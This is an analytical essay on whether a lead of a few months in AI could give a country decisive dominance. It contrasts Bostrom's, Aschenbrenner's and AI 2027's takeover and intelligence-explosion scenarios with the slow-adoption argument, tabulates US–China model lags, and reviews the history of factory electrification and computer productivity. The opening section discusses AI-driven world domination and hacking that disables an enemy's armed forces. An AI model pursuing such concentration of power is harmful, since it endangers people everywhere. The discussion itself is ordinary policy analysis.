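# Productivity J-curves, slow adoption, and whether a short lead in AI could be decisive

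## What a lead of a few months is supposed to decide

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. These technologies have tended to raise a country's output only after a long delay. Factory owners, for example, had electric motors for some forty years before the motors made much difference to productivity. Artificial intelligence (AI) may follow the same course. Some writers argue that if the benefits of AI take decades to arrive, a country gains very little by building the best system a few months before its rival (the lag argument). Others think that a lead of a few months, at the right moment, could decide which country dominates the rest.

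Much of the vocabulary comes from economics. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, sectors or armed forces, as distinct from its invention. A dental practice that bought its first computer in 1995 took part in the diffusion of a machine invented half a century earlier. Buying the computer cost less than adapting the practice to it. Someone had to type in the paper files, the receptionist had to learn a new booking system, and the dentists had to agree on a new way of writing up visits. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning what users must spend on new processes, skills, layouts and products before a technology pays off. The better routine, trained staff and adapted software that the practice owns afterwards are its intangible capital, which consists of lasting assets with no physical form.

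Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. If the practice's staff hours and equipment both grow by 2% and it treats 5% more patients, the remaining 3% is TFP growth. Official statistics miss much intangible capital, which distorts measured TFP growth. During the changeover, staff spend hours building routines that statisticians don't count as output, so the practice looks less productive than it is. Years later, those routines help it treat more patients, but statisticians don't count them as an input, so the practice looks more productive than it is. The productivity J-curve is the resulting path of measured productivity, which first understates true growth and later overstates it.

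A lead is the time between one country or laboratory reaching a given AI capability and its nearest rival doing so. Some writers make much stronger claims than others about what such a lead might decide.

### The claim that months could be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strongest version of the claim its name. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more capable than any human, he asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading notes on the relevant chapter, defines this as superiority in technology and other respects sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may take more than the power to destroy, since the ruler may also have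 to withstand every later attack.

Bostrom compares the leading project's lead over the next with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In his historical examples, the lead ran from a few months to a few years. If the takeoff takes weeks, a project with a lead of months may finish before any other begins. Even a rival that has already begun may be far less capable when the leader finishes, because progress accelerates during the takeoff. If the takeoff takes decades, a lead of months gives almost no advantage.

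Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's notes, objected that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That is a strong reason to doubt that a lone company could do it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a superpower could. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, would outproduce all the others together after a little more than a threefold rise in productivity.

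Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim about countries explicitly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own in a 100-hour ground war. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, because superintelligent systems would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If they did, and each calendar year brought ten years of progress, a lead of two or three years would roughly match the coalition's advantage, while a lead of four months would amount to a little over three years of technology.

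Aschenbrenner's case for a lead of "mere months" therefore also depends, as he says, on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He adds that having the first superintelligences might be enough "even before being broadly deployed", for example through hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces. Such hacking would be a narrow channel, a use of AI that could yield large strategic gains through a small organisation, without economy-wide adoption. Proof that firms take thirty years to reorganise around AI would not refute this part of his case.

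A third version of the claim appears in a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a Chinese company trails its American rival, OpenBrain, by about six months in mid-2026 and by two months in August 2027. In the August chapter, American defence officials wonder whether AI might become so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". This is a question that characters ask, though readers sometimes take it as a forecast. The writers do say that they aim for predictive accuracy, and in their story China's leaders conclude that small differences in AI now mean critical military gaps later. The story also allows for slow adoption. In its 2026, the Pentagon buys OpenBrain's services, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow their integration.

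Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit to which Kokotajlo and Larsen belong, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power among more companies and countries. The proposal to spread power suggests that the group still thinks a concentrated lead is dangerous.

### "Months in a game of decades"

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), states the opposing claim most clearly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term without an agreed meaning. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each give their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and most of them mean a system that performs a broad range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

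Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no government can keep AI secret when hundreds of thousands of people work on it, most of them in private companies. Knowledge of how to build models therefore crosses borders quickly, and countries should roughly keep pace with each other in invention. Countries differ in how well they put inventions to use, whether their own or other people's. The essay relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that this skill matters far more for the economic effects of a general-purpose technology than who invented it. Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in models, but see China further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which no government can fix quickly.

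In their best-known line, they call the effect of American export controls on AI chips "a matter of months in a game of decades". They write that supporters concede that the controls will widen the gap with China by no more than a few months. The comparison with decades assumes that AI has its impact through diffusion and that diffusion takes that long.

Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence begins with an "if", as Aschenbrenner's does, and both conditionals could be true. They believe theirs describes the real world, but they acknowledge a gap in their case in a footnote to the sentence that sets out the hypothesis of a decisive strategic advantage: "We do not analyze military AI in this piece." They therefore reject lasting dominance mainly on economic grounds and leave out the military, where Aschenbrenner expects it to appear. They also concede that AI might come to improve itself without limit,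 and that some effects could be sudden even while wide adoption stays slow, so they want early-warning systems.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, draws a distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that shows where the two camps disagree. Some bottlenecks slow AI progress itself, such as a shortage of computing power, and others slow automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both kinds seriously expects a gradual takeoff over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the bottlenecks on AI progress, arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. One could accept everything that economic historians report about factories and still agree with *AI 2027* on that point.

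There is more agreement than the tone of the debate suggests that a short lead may not be decisive if AI spreads gradually. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the possibility of a decisive military advantage seriously, but grants that the leading state might not gain one if AI spreads as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, because other states could keep rough parity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a military reason for the same doubt. If strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and no single step in AI capability is decisive, a country needs a substantial lead for a decisive advantage, and such a lead may be hard to get.

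### Four premises, and what would count against them

Spelled out, the lag argument has four premises:

1. The gains from a general-purpose technology wait for complementary investment that takes decades.
2. AI is such a technology.
3. National power comes from wide adoption of a technology and not from its first invention.
4. Leads in invention last only months.

If all four hold, a country with a six-month start on a thirty-year process of adoption is less than 2% of the way ahead.

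The claim about complementary investment is about past technologies. A general-purpose technology that raised productivity within a few years of its invention would count against it. Evidence that the known delays had another cause, such as high prices or immature machines, would also count against it, because a technology that was cheap and mature from the start would then spread faster.

Strong evidence that AI differs from electricity would be large gains at firms that add AI to their existing work without redesigning anything, or AI systems that do the redesigning themselves and so shorten the wait for gains. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will serve as drop-in replacements for workers. High numbers of users would be weak evidence either way, because people can try a tool for years before it changes what their employer produces.

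Of the four premises, the one about national power is the easiest to challenge, because one good counterexample damages it. The counterexample would be a small organisation that turned a new technology into a large strategic gain while the surrounding economy stayed as it was. Narayanan and Kapoor mention such a case themselves. They write that the atomic bomb had an immediate impact and brought in a new world order, which is why they consider it a false analogy for AGI. The bomb shows that wide adoption is not the only source of power, so the premise has to be that AI offers no comparable route to it, and that claim needs its own evidence.

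Gaps that grow over time, or signs that a leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, would count against the premise about short leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this feedback as a common element of the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does the research, any gap widens at an increasing pace and a small lead becomes insurmountable. The doctrine also holds that better AI leads to novel weapons, so power does not have to wait for wide adoption. Its holders thus dispute the lag argument on two points, and they need to be right about both, because a laboratory that pulled years ahead in AI but could use its systems only through a slow-moving economy would not dominate anyone soon.

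The inference also rests on the unstated assumption that a small head start does not compound during adoption. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback widens until the rival can no longer restore the balance. If that can happen, slow adoption might help the leader.

### How long the leads are now

Most measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. It compares American models with Chinese ones, and open-weight models, which anyone may download, with closed models, which stay under their developers' control. It has also published an earlier estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and its *Open-weight models* collects its newer findings. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford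 report shows* (2026) reports on Stanford University's AI Index, which also compares the two countries.

| Comparison | Gap | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general capability | 4 months on average; 8 index points | Since January 2026 (published May 2026) | Epoch AI |
| The same comparison, earlier estimate | 3 months on average; about 7 points | Before the 2026 estimate | Epoch AI |
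| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind US models, general capability | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Top US model ahead of its Chinese rival, test score | 2.7% | March 2026 | Business Today |

On Epoch's cyber index, the open-weight lag sets an upper limit on China's lag, because the highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. China is therefore at most six to seven months behind on that index, and less if a Chinese company has a better closed model.

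Epoch and Stanford disagree about which country has led. According to Epoch's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. According to Stanford's AI Index, American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and the gap has "effectively closed." That gap is a 2.7% difference in scores, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast those scores rise.

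Even on a single index, the same gap in points can convert to different numbers of months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap of 2026 equals about seven months, but Epoch reports four for the same models. Faster progress in early 2026 could explain part of the difference, and the way the lag is defined may explain more. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear in jumps, so an analyst must either match the laggard to the nearest frontier model above or below it, or fit smooth lines to both series, and each choice gives a different number of months.

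The published figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, by the developers of the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies sometimes run the open models they host badly, which can make the gap look larger than it is. Release dates also don't account for models that laboratories keep to themselves.

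All of these estimates fall well short of the two years that Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead, and most are closer to the two months that he thinks leave no margin for safety. His Gulf War comparison therefore does not fit the present gap between the United States and China, and only his conditional claim about a lead of months does. On Epoch's figures, Chinese developers have taken seven months on average to match a given American model but have never moved ahead, so the American lead has so far lasted for years even though it is only months long. For a technology that pays off through the whole economy, the relevant measure is the length of the gap. If a future capability gave an advantage through a narrow channel instead, the leading country would have it to itself for about seven months.

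## How electric motors changed factories, and why it took forty years

Economists who believe that a general-purpose technology pays off only after decades of complementary investment usually start with the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) made it the standard example by comparing the dynamo, which generates electricity, with the computer, whose benefits were then hard to find in productivity figures. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) had already reconstructed the change from what engineers and factory managers wrote at the time.

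### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1880 a typical factory had a single source of power, a steam engine or a water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter parallel shafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. In large plants, belts also ran through holes in the ceiling to the next floor, and fire could spread through these holes. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. When a line shaft or the engine broke down, work stopped in a whole room or in the entire factory.

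Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, with motors that usually had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced larger motors in 1885. Factory owners replaced their steam engines with these and left everything else as it was. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, got cheap electricity from a dam upriver, but it used one motor in the basement to drive 1,200 looms through the same shafts and belts as before.

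In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft, a system called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors that together turned about a mile of shafting. A manager could shut down one department while the others ran, or run one at night without turning every shaft in the plant. Manufacturers could also place departments more freely. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive by belts from a single shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Within each group, though, the machines still had to stand where a belt could reach them.

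Unit drive did away with the shafts and gave every machine its own motor. Each motor had to meet its machine's heaviest load, whereas a motor driving a group needed to meet only the group's average load plus a safety margin, because the machines rarely all worked hard at once. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, and in the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines.

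The extra motors were worth buying because an owner could run a wire almost anywhere, while a shaft had to run in a straight line and lost power to friction. In the estimates Devine collected, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the steam engine's power. Builders therefore had good reason to keep machines close to the engine, so they stacked them on several floors and made the roofs and walls strong enough to carry the shafting. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work, so a half-finished part might travel to the far end of the building for one operation and back for the next.

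Once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor under a lightweight roof. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes these single-storey, linear layouts as a main advantage of unit drive, because materials moved through the plant faster and more reliably. Overhead cranes could now travel where the belts had been, and some new buildings had skylights. Group drive had offered part of this freedom, and Henry Ford's Highland Park plant, the most famous example of flow production, used both systems. But only unit drive let a manager move one machine without rehanging a shaft or stopping the others.

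Electric motors saved energy, but their effect on output mattered far more. Fuel for generating electricity, or purchased electricity, usually made up between 0.5 and 3% of the cost of making a product, so even halving that expense would have saved little. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that production often rose by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts. These were enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings, and an ordinary factory probably gained less, but their accounts show that the best-informed manufacturers knew unit drive could raise output some twenty years before it became common.

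### Why owners waited

The first central generating stations, which sold electricity to nearby customers, date from 1881 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). The table shows what share of the power capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing came from electric motors.

| Year | Electric share | Source |
|---|---|---|
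| End of the 1880s | Well under 0.5% | David |
| 1899 | About 5% | David |
| 1904 | 11% | David |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | Devine |
| 1919 | 53% | Devine |
| 1929 | 78% | Devine |

These figures count every motor, including those that only turned an old line shaft. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used group drive and which used unit drive. Devine infers that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War, based on engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to say which system was better without knowing all the conditions in a plant.

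One reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. An owner who replaced a serviceable factory had to recover the whole price of the new one from lower running costs and higher output, while an owner who needed a new factory anyway had to recover only the extra cost of equipping it with motors. Waiting was therefore often sensible, and David and Wright attribute much of the slow pace before the 1920s to it. Group drive suited owners who were waiting, because they could add a few motors to their existing equipment. Unit drive spread with new buildings, so it advanced in the 1920s, when firms invested heavily in new plant. Some old plants kept their line shafts much longer, including a shoe factory in Maine that drove them with an electric motor until 1962.

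Electricity was also expensive for the factories that needed the most of it. By 1891 a small workshop could usually buy electric power for less than it cost to run a small, inefficient steam engine. Large factories had efficient engines, and the new electricity companies either charged too much for large amounts of power or could not supply them. Many manufacturers who wanted motors had to generate their own electricity, which still powered 64% of factory motor capacity in 1909. In 1919, 57% of the capacity ran on purchased electricity.

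In between, the companies had installed steam turbines, which made electricity more cheaply the larger they were, and had used alternating current to send it over long distances. They had also bought small local systems and joined them together. David and Wright add a political cause. Once state governments had largely replaced town governments as the companies' regulators, investors could finance networks that covered whole regions. The companies' rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, more than thirty years after the first central station opened.

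To gain from unit drive, an owner with cheap power and a new building still needed engineers who could plan the change, and few manufacturers had them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because it sold more electricity if the conversion went well. The machines were another obstacle, since toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models to unit drive. F. B. Duncan, an engineer, argued that year that there would be no lasting progress until someone redesigned the tool and the motor for each other. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as no more than a trend.

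Only some of these causes support the lag argument. Planning a new layout, learning to run it and constructing a new building designed around the motor are complementary investments. Expensive electricity and unsuitable lathes are signs that the technology itself was costly and unfinished. A manufacturer who could not buy affordable power until 1917 did not spend the years from 1883 until then reorganising his factory. The forty years between the first factory motors and the surge in productivity therefore include several delays, so they are only an upper limit on how long reorganisation took.

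### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades at less than 1% a year. They cite the economist John Kendrick's estimate that the gain over the decade was 76%. Thirty years of growth at just under 1% add up to about 35%, so manufacturers gained roughly twice as much in ten years as in the previous thirty. The First World War does not explain the break. Labour productivity, for which annual figures exist, grew at a trend rate of 1.5% a year before the war, from 1899 to 1914, and 5.1% a year after it, from 1919 to 1929.

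The surge was also broad. Productivity grew faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19 in 13 of 14 industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had grown exceptionally fast in the earlier decade. Separate inventions in separate industries would probably have produced more uneven gains, so David and Wright look for causes that affected nearly every manufacturer at once. Electrification fits, since electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80% between 1919 and 1929.

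Their best evidence for the role of electrification is the amount of capital manufacturers needed. Between 1899 and 1909, capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups. In the 1920s it fell in all but two. Unit drive should have had this effect, because owners no longer paid for heavy shafting and reinforced buildings, and machines spent less time idle for lack of material. Output per unit of capital also rose most in the industries that electrified most, and the correlation grew stronger over the decade. David uses secondary motors, which drove the tools and machines on the factory floor, as a proxy for unit drive, and finds that the rise in TFP was closely associated with their spread.

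But labour also became more expensive in the same years. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans had arrived in the United States each year. The war cut off this supply of workers, and Congress then kept it cut off by law. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright regard these labour changes as largely independent of electrification, and they attribute the unusually fast growth of the 1920s to both together.

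Industries that made the largest gains in output per worker also tended to make large gains in output per unit of capital. Expensive labour alone would not have produced this pattern, because if employers had simply bought machines to replace workers, output per unit of capital would have fallen as output per worker rose. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. A stoppage at one point in an electrified plant could disrupt everything after it, so managers valued experienced and reliable people. A worker whose machine had its own motor could also specialise and use more judgement.

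We can't tell from this evidence how much of the 5% a year came from electricity. Ford's assembly methods spread in the same decade, and British manufacturers also electrified between the wars, but their productivity growth accelerated much less. The correlations across industries may also overstate the effect of motors, because an industry that was building new factories for some other reason, such as booming demand, would have installed many motors and become more productive even if the motors had contributed little.

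### Where power was cheap, the gains came early

A better test needs manufacturers who got cheap electricity early for reasons unrelated to how well they ran their businesses. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) finds them near waterfalls and dams. Hydroelectric stations made much cheaper electricity than most other power stations, but early power lines could not carry it far at a reasonable cost. The paper counts a county as having access if its centre lay within 70 km of a hydroelectric station on a census map of 1912.

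Being near a station mattered most to industries that used a lot of power, such as flour milling. If these industries pulled ahead of less power-hungry ones in counties near the stations, and did so less elsewhere, cheap electricity is the likely reason. In simplified form, the equation that the researchers estimate for each census year is:

growth since 1890 = γ × (power use of the industry in 1890) × (hydropower nearby) + industry effect + county effect + error

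"Growth" here is the change in the logarithm of an outcome such as value added per worker, where value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of what it buys from other businesses. "Hydropower nearby" equals one for counties with access and zero for the others. The industry effect absorbs whatever helped an industry nationwide, such as a new steelmaking process, and the county effect absorbs whatever helped all the manufacturers in one place, such as a good river port. With both effects accounted for, γ measures the extra growth of power-hungry industries near hydropower. The data run from 1890 to 1940 and cover large urban counties, which had between a third and a half of American manufacturing in most years.

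Productivity in power-intensive industries was already growing faster near the hydroelectric stations by 1900, when motors supplied only about 5% of factory power nationally. By 1920, an industry at the 75th percentile of power use had gained an extra 10% in productivity over one at the 25th percentile, compared with the same two industries in counties without hydropower. The researchers find no clear sign that power-intensive industries in the counties with hydropower were ahead in 1880, before factories could buy electricity.

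Manufacturers in these places also reorganised early. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, industries that used a lot of power had more capital, relatively more low-skilled production workers, fewer craftsmen and a wider variety of occupations. Earlier historians had expected such changes to come only after a long delay. Fiszbein and colleagues also find a long delay before the gains appear when they ignore location and compare industries across the whole country, because the national figures mix the few manufacturers who had cheap power with the many who did not. They conclude that most owners adopted electricity late mainly because adopting it earlier would have brought them little net benefit.

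I trust the timing more than the size of the effect. The 10% is a difference between kinds of industry and kinds of place, so it does not measure the total gain from electrification. It is also a gain in output per worker, some of which would have come from extra machinery even without better organisation.

The same comparison shows a gap of only about 10% in electricity use, and a one-for-one return seems high for something that made up so little of most manufacturers' costs. The censuses also came ten years apart, so "immediate" gains mean gains within a decade. The April 2024 version of the study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

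The censuses also don't record whether a factory used group drive or unit drive. Fiszbein and colleagues accept that much of the early gain may have come directly from cheaper energy, with reorganisation adding to it. Manufacturers near the dams may therefore have had some of the benefits by 1900 but still waited, like everyone else, for the full advantages of the single-storey plant. Some trades did not wait, and the researchers point to printing, where firms switched to unit drive quickly.

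The lag argument is about whole countries, and for the United States as a whole the delay was real. But early adopters show that manufacturers could begin to reorganise and gain within about ten years once they had cheap power and a use for it. Much of the remaining delay came from the slow spread of affordable electricity and the long life of old factories. Firms could adopt a technology that worked in their existing buildings without waiting for old factories to wear out. David and Wright warn against assuming that a later technology will follow the dynamo's timetable.

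## Computers and the productivity paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have since called this puzzle the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox, and Paul David turned to the history of the dynamo to explain it. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% from 1979 to 1997. TFP growth fell from 2.2% a year to 0.3%.

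Labour productivity growth then recovered, rising from about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7% in the second half, according to *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000). The surge lasted until about 2004. An extra percentage point a year for nine years makes output per hour about 9% higher, which is a large gain for a rich country but far short of the threefold rise that would let the United States outproduce the rest of the world.

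Over the following decade, measured productivity growth fell by half or more across the rich countries, and later in many large emerging economies. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this a "redux" of the Solow paradox. Economists still disagree about why computers took so long to raise productivity, and only some blame slow reorganisation.

### Firms that needed years to reorganise

David blames slow complementary investment, which he expects to take firms and governments decades. He adds that in the meantime firms also spend money on ideas that fail, and their old equipment becomes less productive. Writing in January 2000, when the surge was only a few years old, he thought a strong recovery was likely but not certain.

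Data on individual firms provide a better test than national statistics. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) compared the growth of computer stock with the growth of productivity at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Computers contributed about as much as a normal investment would over one year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years. If computers were useful on their own, they would have delivered most of their benefit in the first year, so Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that firms were also making large, slow investments in their own organisation.

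Errors in the data could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a survey misstates a firm's computer stock by 10% each year. That error can hide a real change of 5% over one year, but not a doubling over seven years, so the short-run effect of computers will look too small. Firms that were already becoming more productive may also have had more money to spend on computers.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked whether computers, new ways of working and new products complement one another, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that has the others. If so, firms that invest heavily in one should tend to invest in the others, and firms that combine them should produce more than the separate contributions would predict. They found evidence of both patterns. In their 1999 working paper, the new ways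 of working include broader jobs for ordinary workers, more decisions at lower levels and more teams that manage themselves.

These studies are good evidence that firms got the full productivity gains from computers only if they reorganised. But they suggest a wait of five to seven years, much shorter than the decades required for the lag argument to hold. Brynjolfsson and Hitt could not have detected a much longer wait in eight years of data, so seven years is not an upper limit. A country also takes longer than a firm, because firms start at different times, as they did with electricity.

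Some economists have even argued that learning to use computers caused the slowdown of the 1970s. Oliner and Sichel discuss an estimate by Michael Kiley, their colleague at the Federal Reserve, who assumed that every new computer disrupts the work of the firm that installs it. On that assumption, he estimated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s, because firms were buying so many that the disruption outweighed the benefits. Oliner and Sichel think Kiley exaggerated. His method implies that the costs of training, user support and maintenance fall sharply once the buying boom ends, but firms with mature systems keep paying them.

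### Too few computers to matter

An earlier study, Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, disputed that there was a puzzle at all. It used growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources. For computers, the method amounts to two equations:

contribution to growth = computers' share of national income × growth rate of the computer stock

computers' share of national income = (net return + yearly loss of value) × value of the computer stock ÷ national income

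Computers become obsolete quickly. Between 1970 and 1992 they lost about 24.3% of their value a year, so a computer had to bring in 36.6% of its value every year to match the 12.3% that other business investments earned. Even at that rate, computers earned only 0.6% of national income, because in 1993 they made up just 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings. The stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year, so it added about 0.16 percentage points to annual growth.

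Oliner and Sichel then tried more generous assumptions. An earlier study of large firms by Brynjolfsson and Hitt had estimated that computers earned 81% of their value each year. With that figure, the contribution of computers in 1987–91 rises to only 0.35 percentage points, compared with a fall in productivity growth of about 1.5 points in the early 1970s. Adding software and the staff who run the machines would roughly double the hardware's contribution. So computers could have been excellent investments for the firms that bought them but still too scarce to change the national figures.

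On this account, productivity gains were delayed because firms took time to accumulate computers as prices fell by 11 to 19% a year, rather than because they took time to reorganise. But growth accounting doesn't explain why the stock of computers stayed small. High prices are one reason, and slow reorganisation may have been another, since a manager who had not worked out how to use ten computers would not have bought a hundred.

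The method is also poor at forecasting. In 1994 Oliner and Sichel expected that fast growth in computer and software purchases alone probably would not raise economic growth much. Real business investment in computers then more than quadrupled in the four years after 1995. They later estimated that computers, software and communication equipment together added about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth in 1996–99, twice as much as in the early 1990s.

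### Makers and users in the 1990s surge

Robert Gordon, an economist known for his doubts about the computer revolution, argued that most of the American economy had not taken part in the surge. As Oliner and Sichel describe his work, he first subtracted the temporary boost that a boom gives productivity and the effects of changes in how statisticians measure prices. That left an acceleration of about 0.3 points a year, all of which he traced to computer manufacturing.

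An industry this small can have this effect if its productivity grows fast enough. In the late 1990s computer makers accounted for about 1.5% of business output, and their labour productivity grew by 35.1% a year, which contributed roughly 0.5 points to annual productivity growth. Before the surge, their share was 0.9% and their productivity grew by 25.1% a year, which contributed about 0.2 points. Computer makers therefore added about 0.3 points to the acceleration. After the government revised its data, Gordon put the total acceleration at 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points for other causes.

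Oliner and Sichel agree with Gordon about the firms that make computers but not about the firms that use them. They attribute a quarter of a percentage point of the roughly one-point acceleration in productivity growth to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them, and almost half a point to firms' growing use of information technology (IT). The table shows a later version of their estimates for American businesses outside farming, in percentage points a year, as presented in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003).

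| Source of growth in labour productivity | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More of other capital per hour worked | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| TFP growth in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| All other TFP growth | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

If reorganisation had let firms get more out of the same machines and workers, the gain should appear under "all other TFP growth". That figure fell slightly between the early and late 1990s, and the two IT rows account for the entire acceleration. Crafts reported in 2001, using earlier data, that TFP growth outside the making of IT rose from 0.51% to 1.13% a year, and many economists took part of this rise as a sign that reorganisation was raising productivity. The rise does not appear in the later figures, which cover an extra year and attribute more TFP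 growth to IT producers.

The surge in the national figures can be explained without delayed reorganisation, though reorganisation may still have contributed. Managers who had learned to use computers well had a reason to buy more, and growth accounting would attribute the resulting growth to IT capital. The early part of the productivity J-curve may also have hidden some of the gains.

Gordon's explanation weakens a different part of the lag argument, the third premise that national power comes from wide adoption. A country that gains mainly by producing the new technology would be an exception, because it doesn't have to wait for the rest of its economy to adapt, although its producers need customers somewhere. On these figures, the gain is a few tenths of a percentage point a year, which is too little to make any country dominant.

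### Growth that statisticians missed

Computers may also have raised output earlier than the official figures suggest. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing inflation from the value of sales, so if they overestimate inflation, they underestimate growth. In 1997 the Boskin Commission concluded that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year.

David checked whether an error of that size could explain the slowdown. On his figures, TFP grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% from 1966 to 1989. If he added the full 1.1 points to the later period alone, growth would still have been lower than in the earlier one, and the commission had found no sign that the error began in the 1960s. He also considered the shift towards industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance and construction. Their share of private output rose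 from about 50% to 60%, but this accounts for less than 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity.

David takes errors in measuring new products more seriously. Statisticians often added a product to their price indexes only after it had gained a large market share, so they missed its steepest price falls. By David's rough calculation, new products rose from about 9% of an average American supermarket's range in 1975 to 46% in 1992. Computers helped firms design and sell these products, so they may have enlarged the measurement error that hid their own benefits.

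A country gains these benefits even if nobody counts them. To the extent that mismeasurement explains the paradox, the true lag was shorter than the measured one, which weakens the case that the gains take decades to arrive. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reach a similar view in their review *Beyond Computation* (2000), based on research on firms, where the link between computers and productivity appeared well before the national surge. David thinks that reorganisation, exaggerated hopes and mismeasurement each explain part of the paradox.

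### Steam, electricity and computers compared

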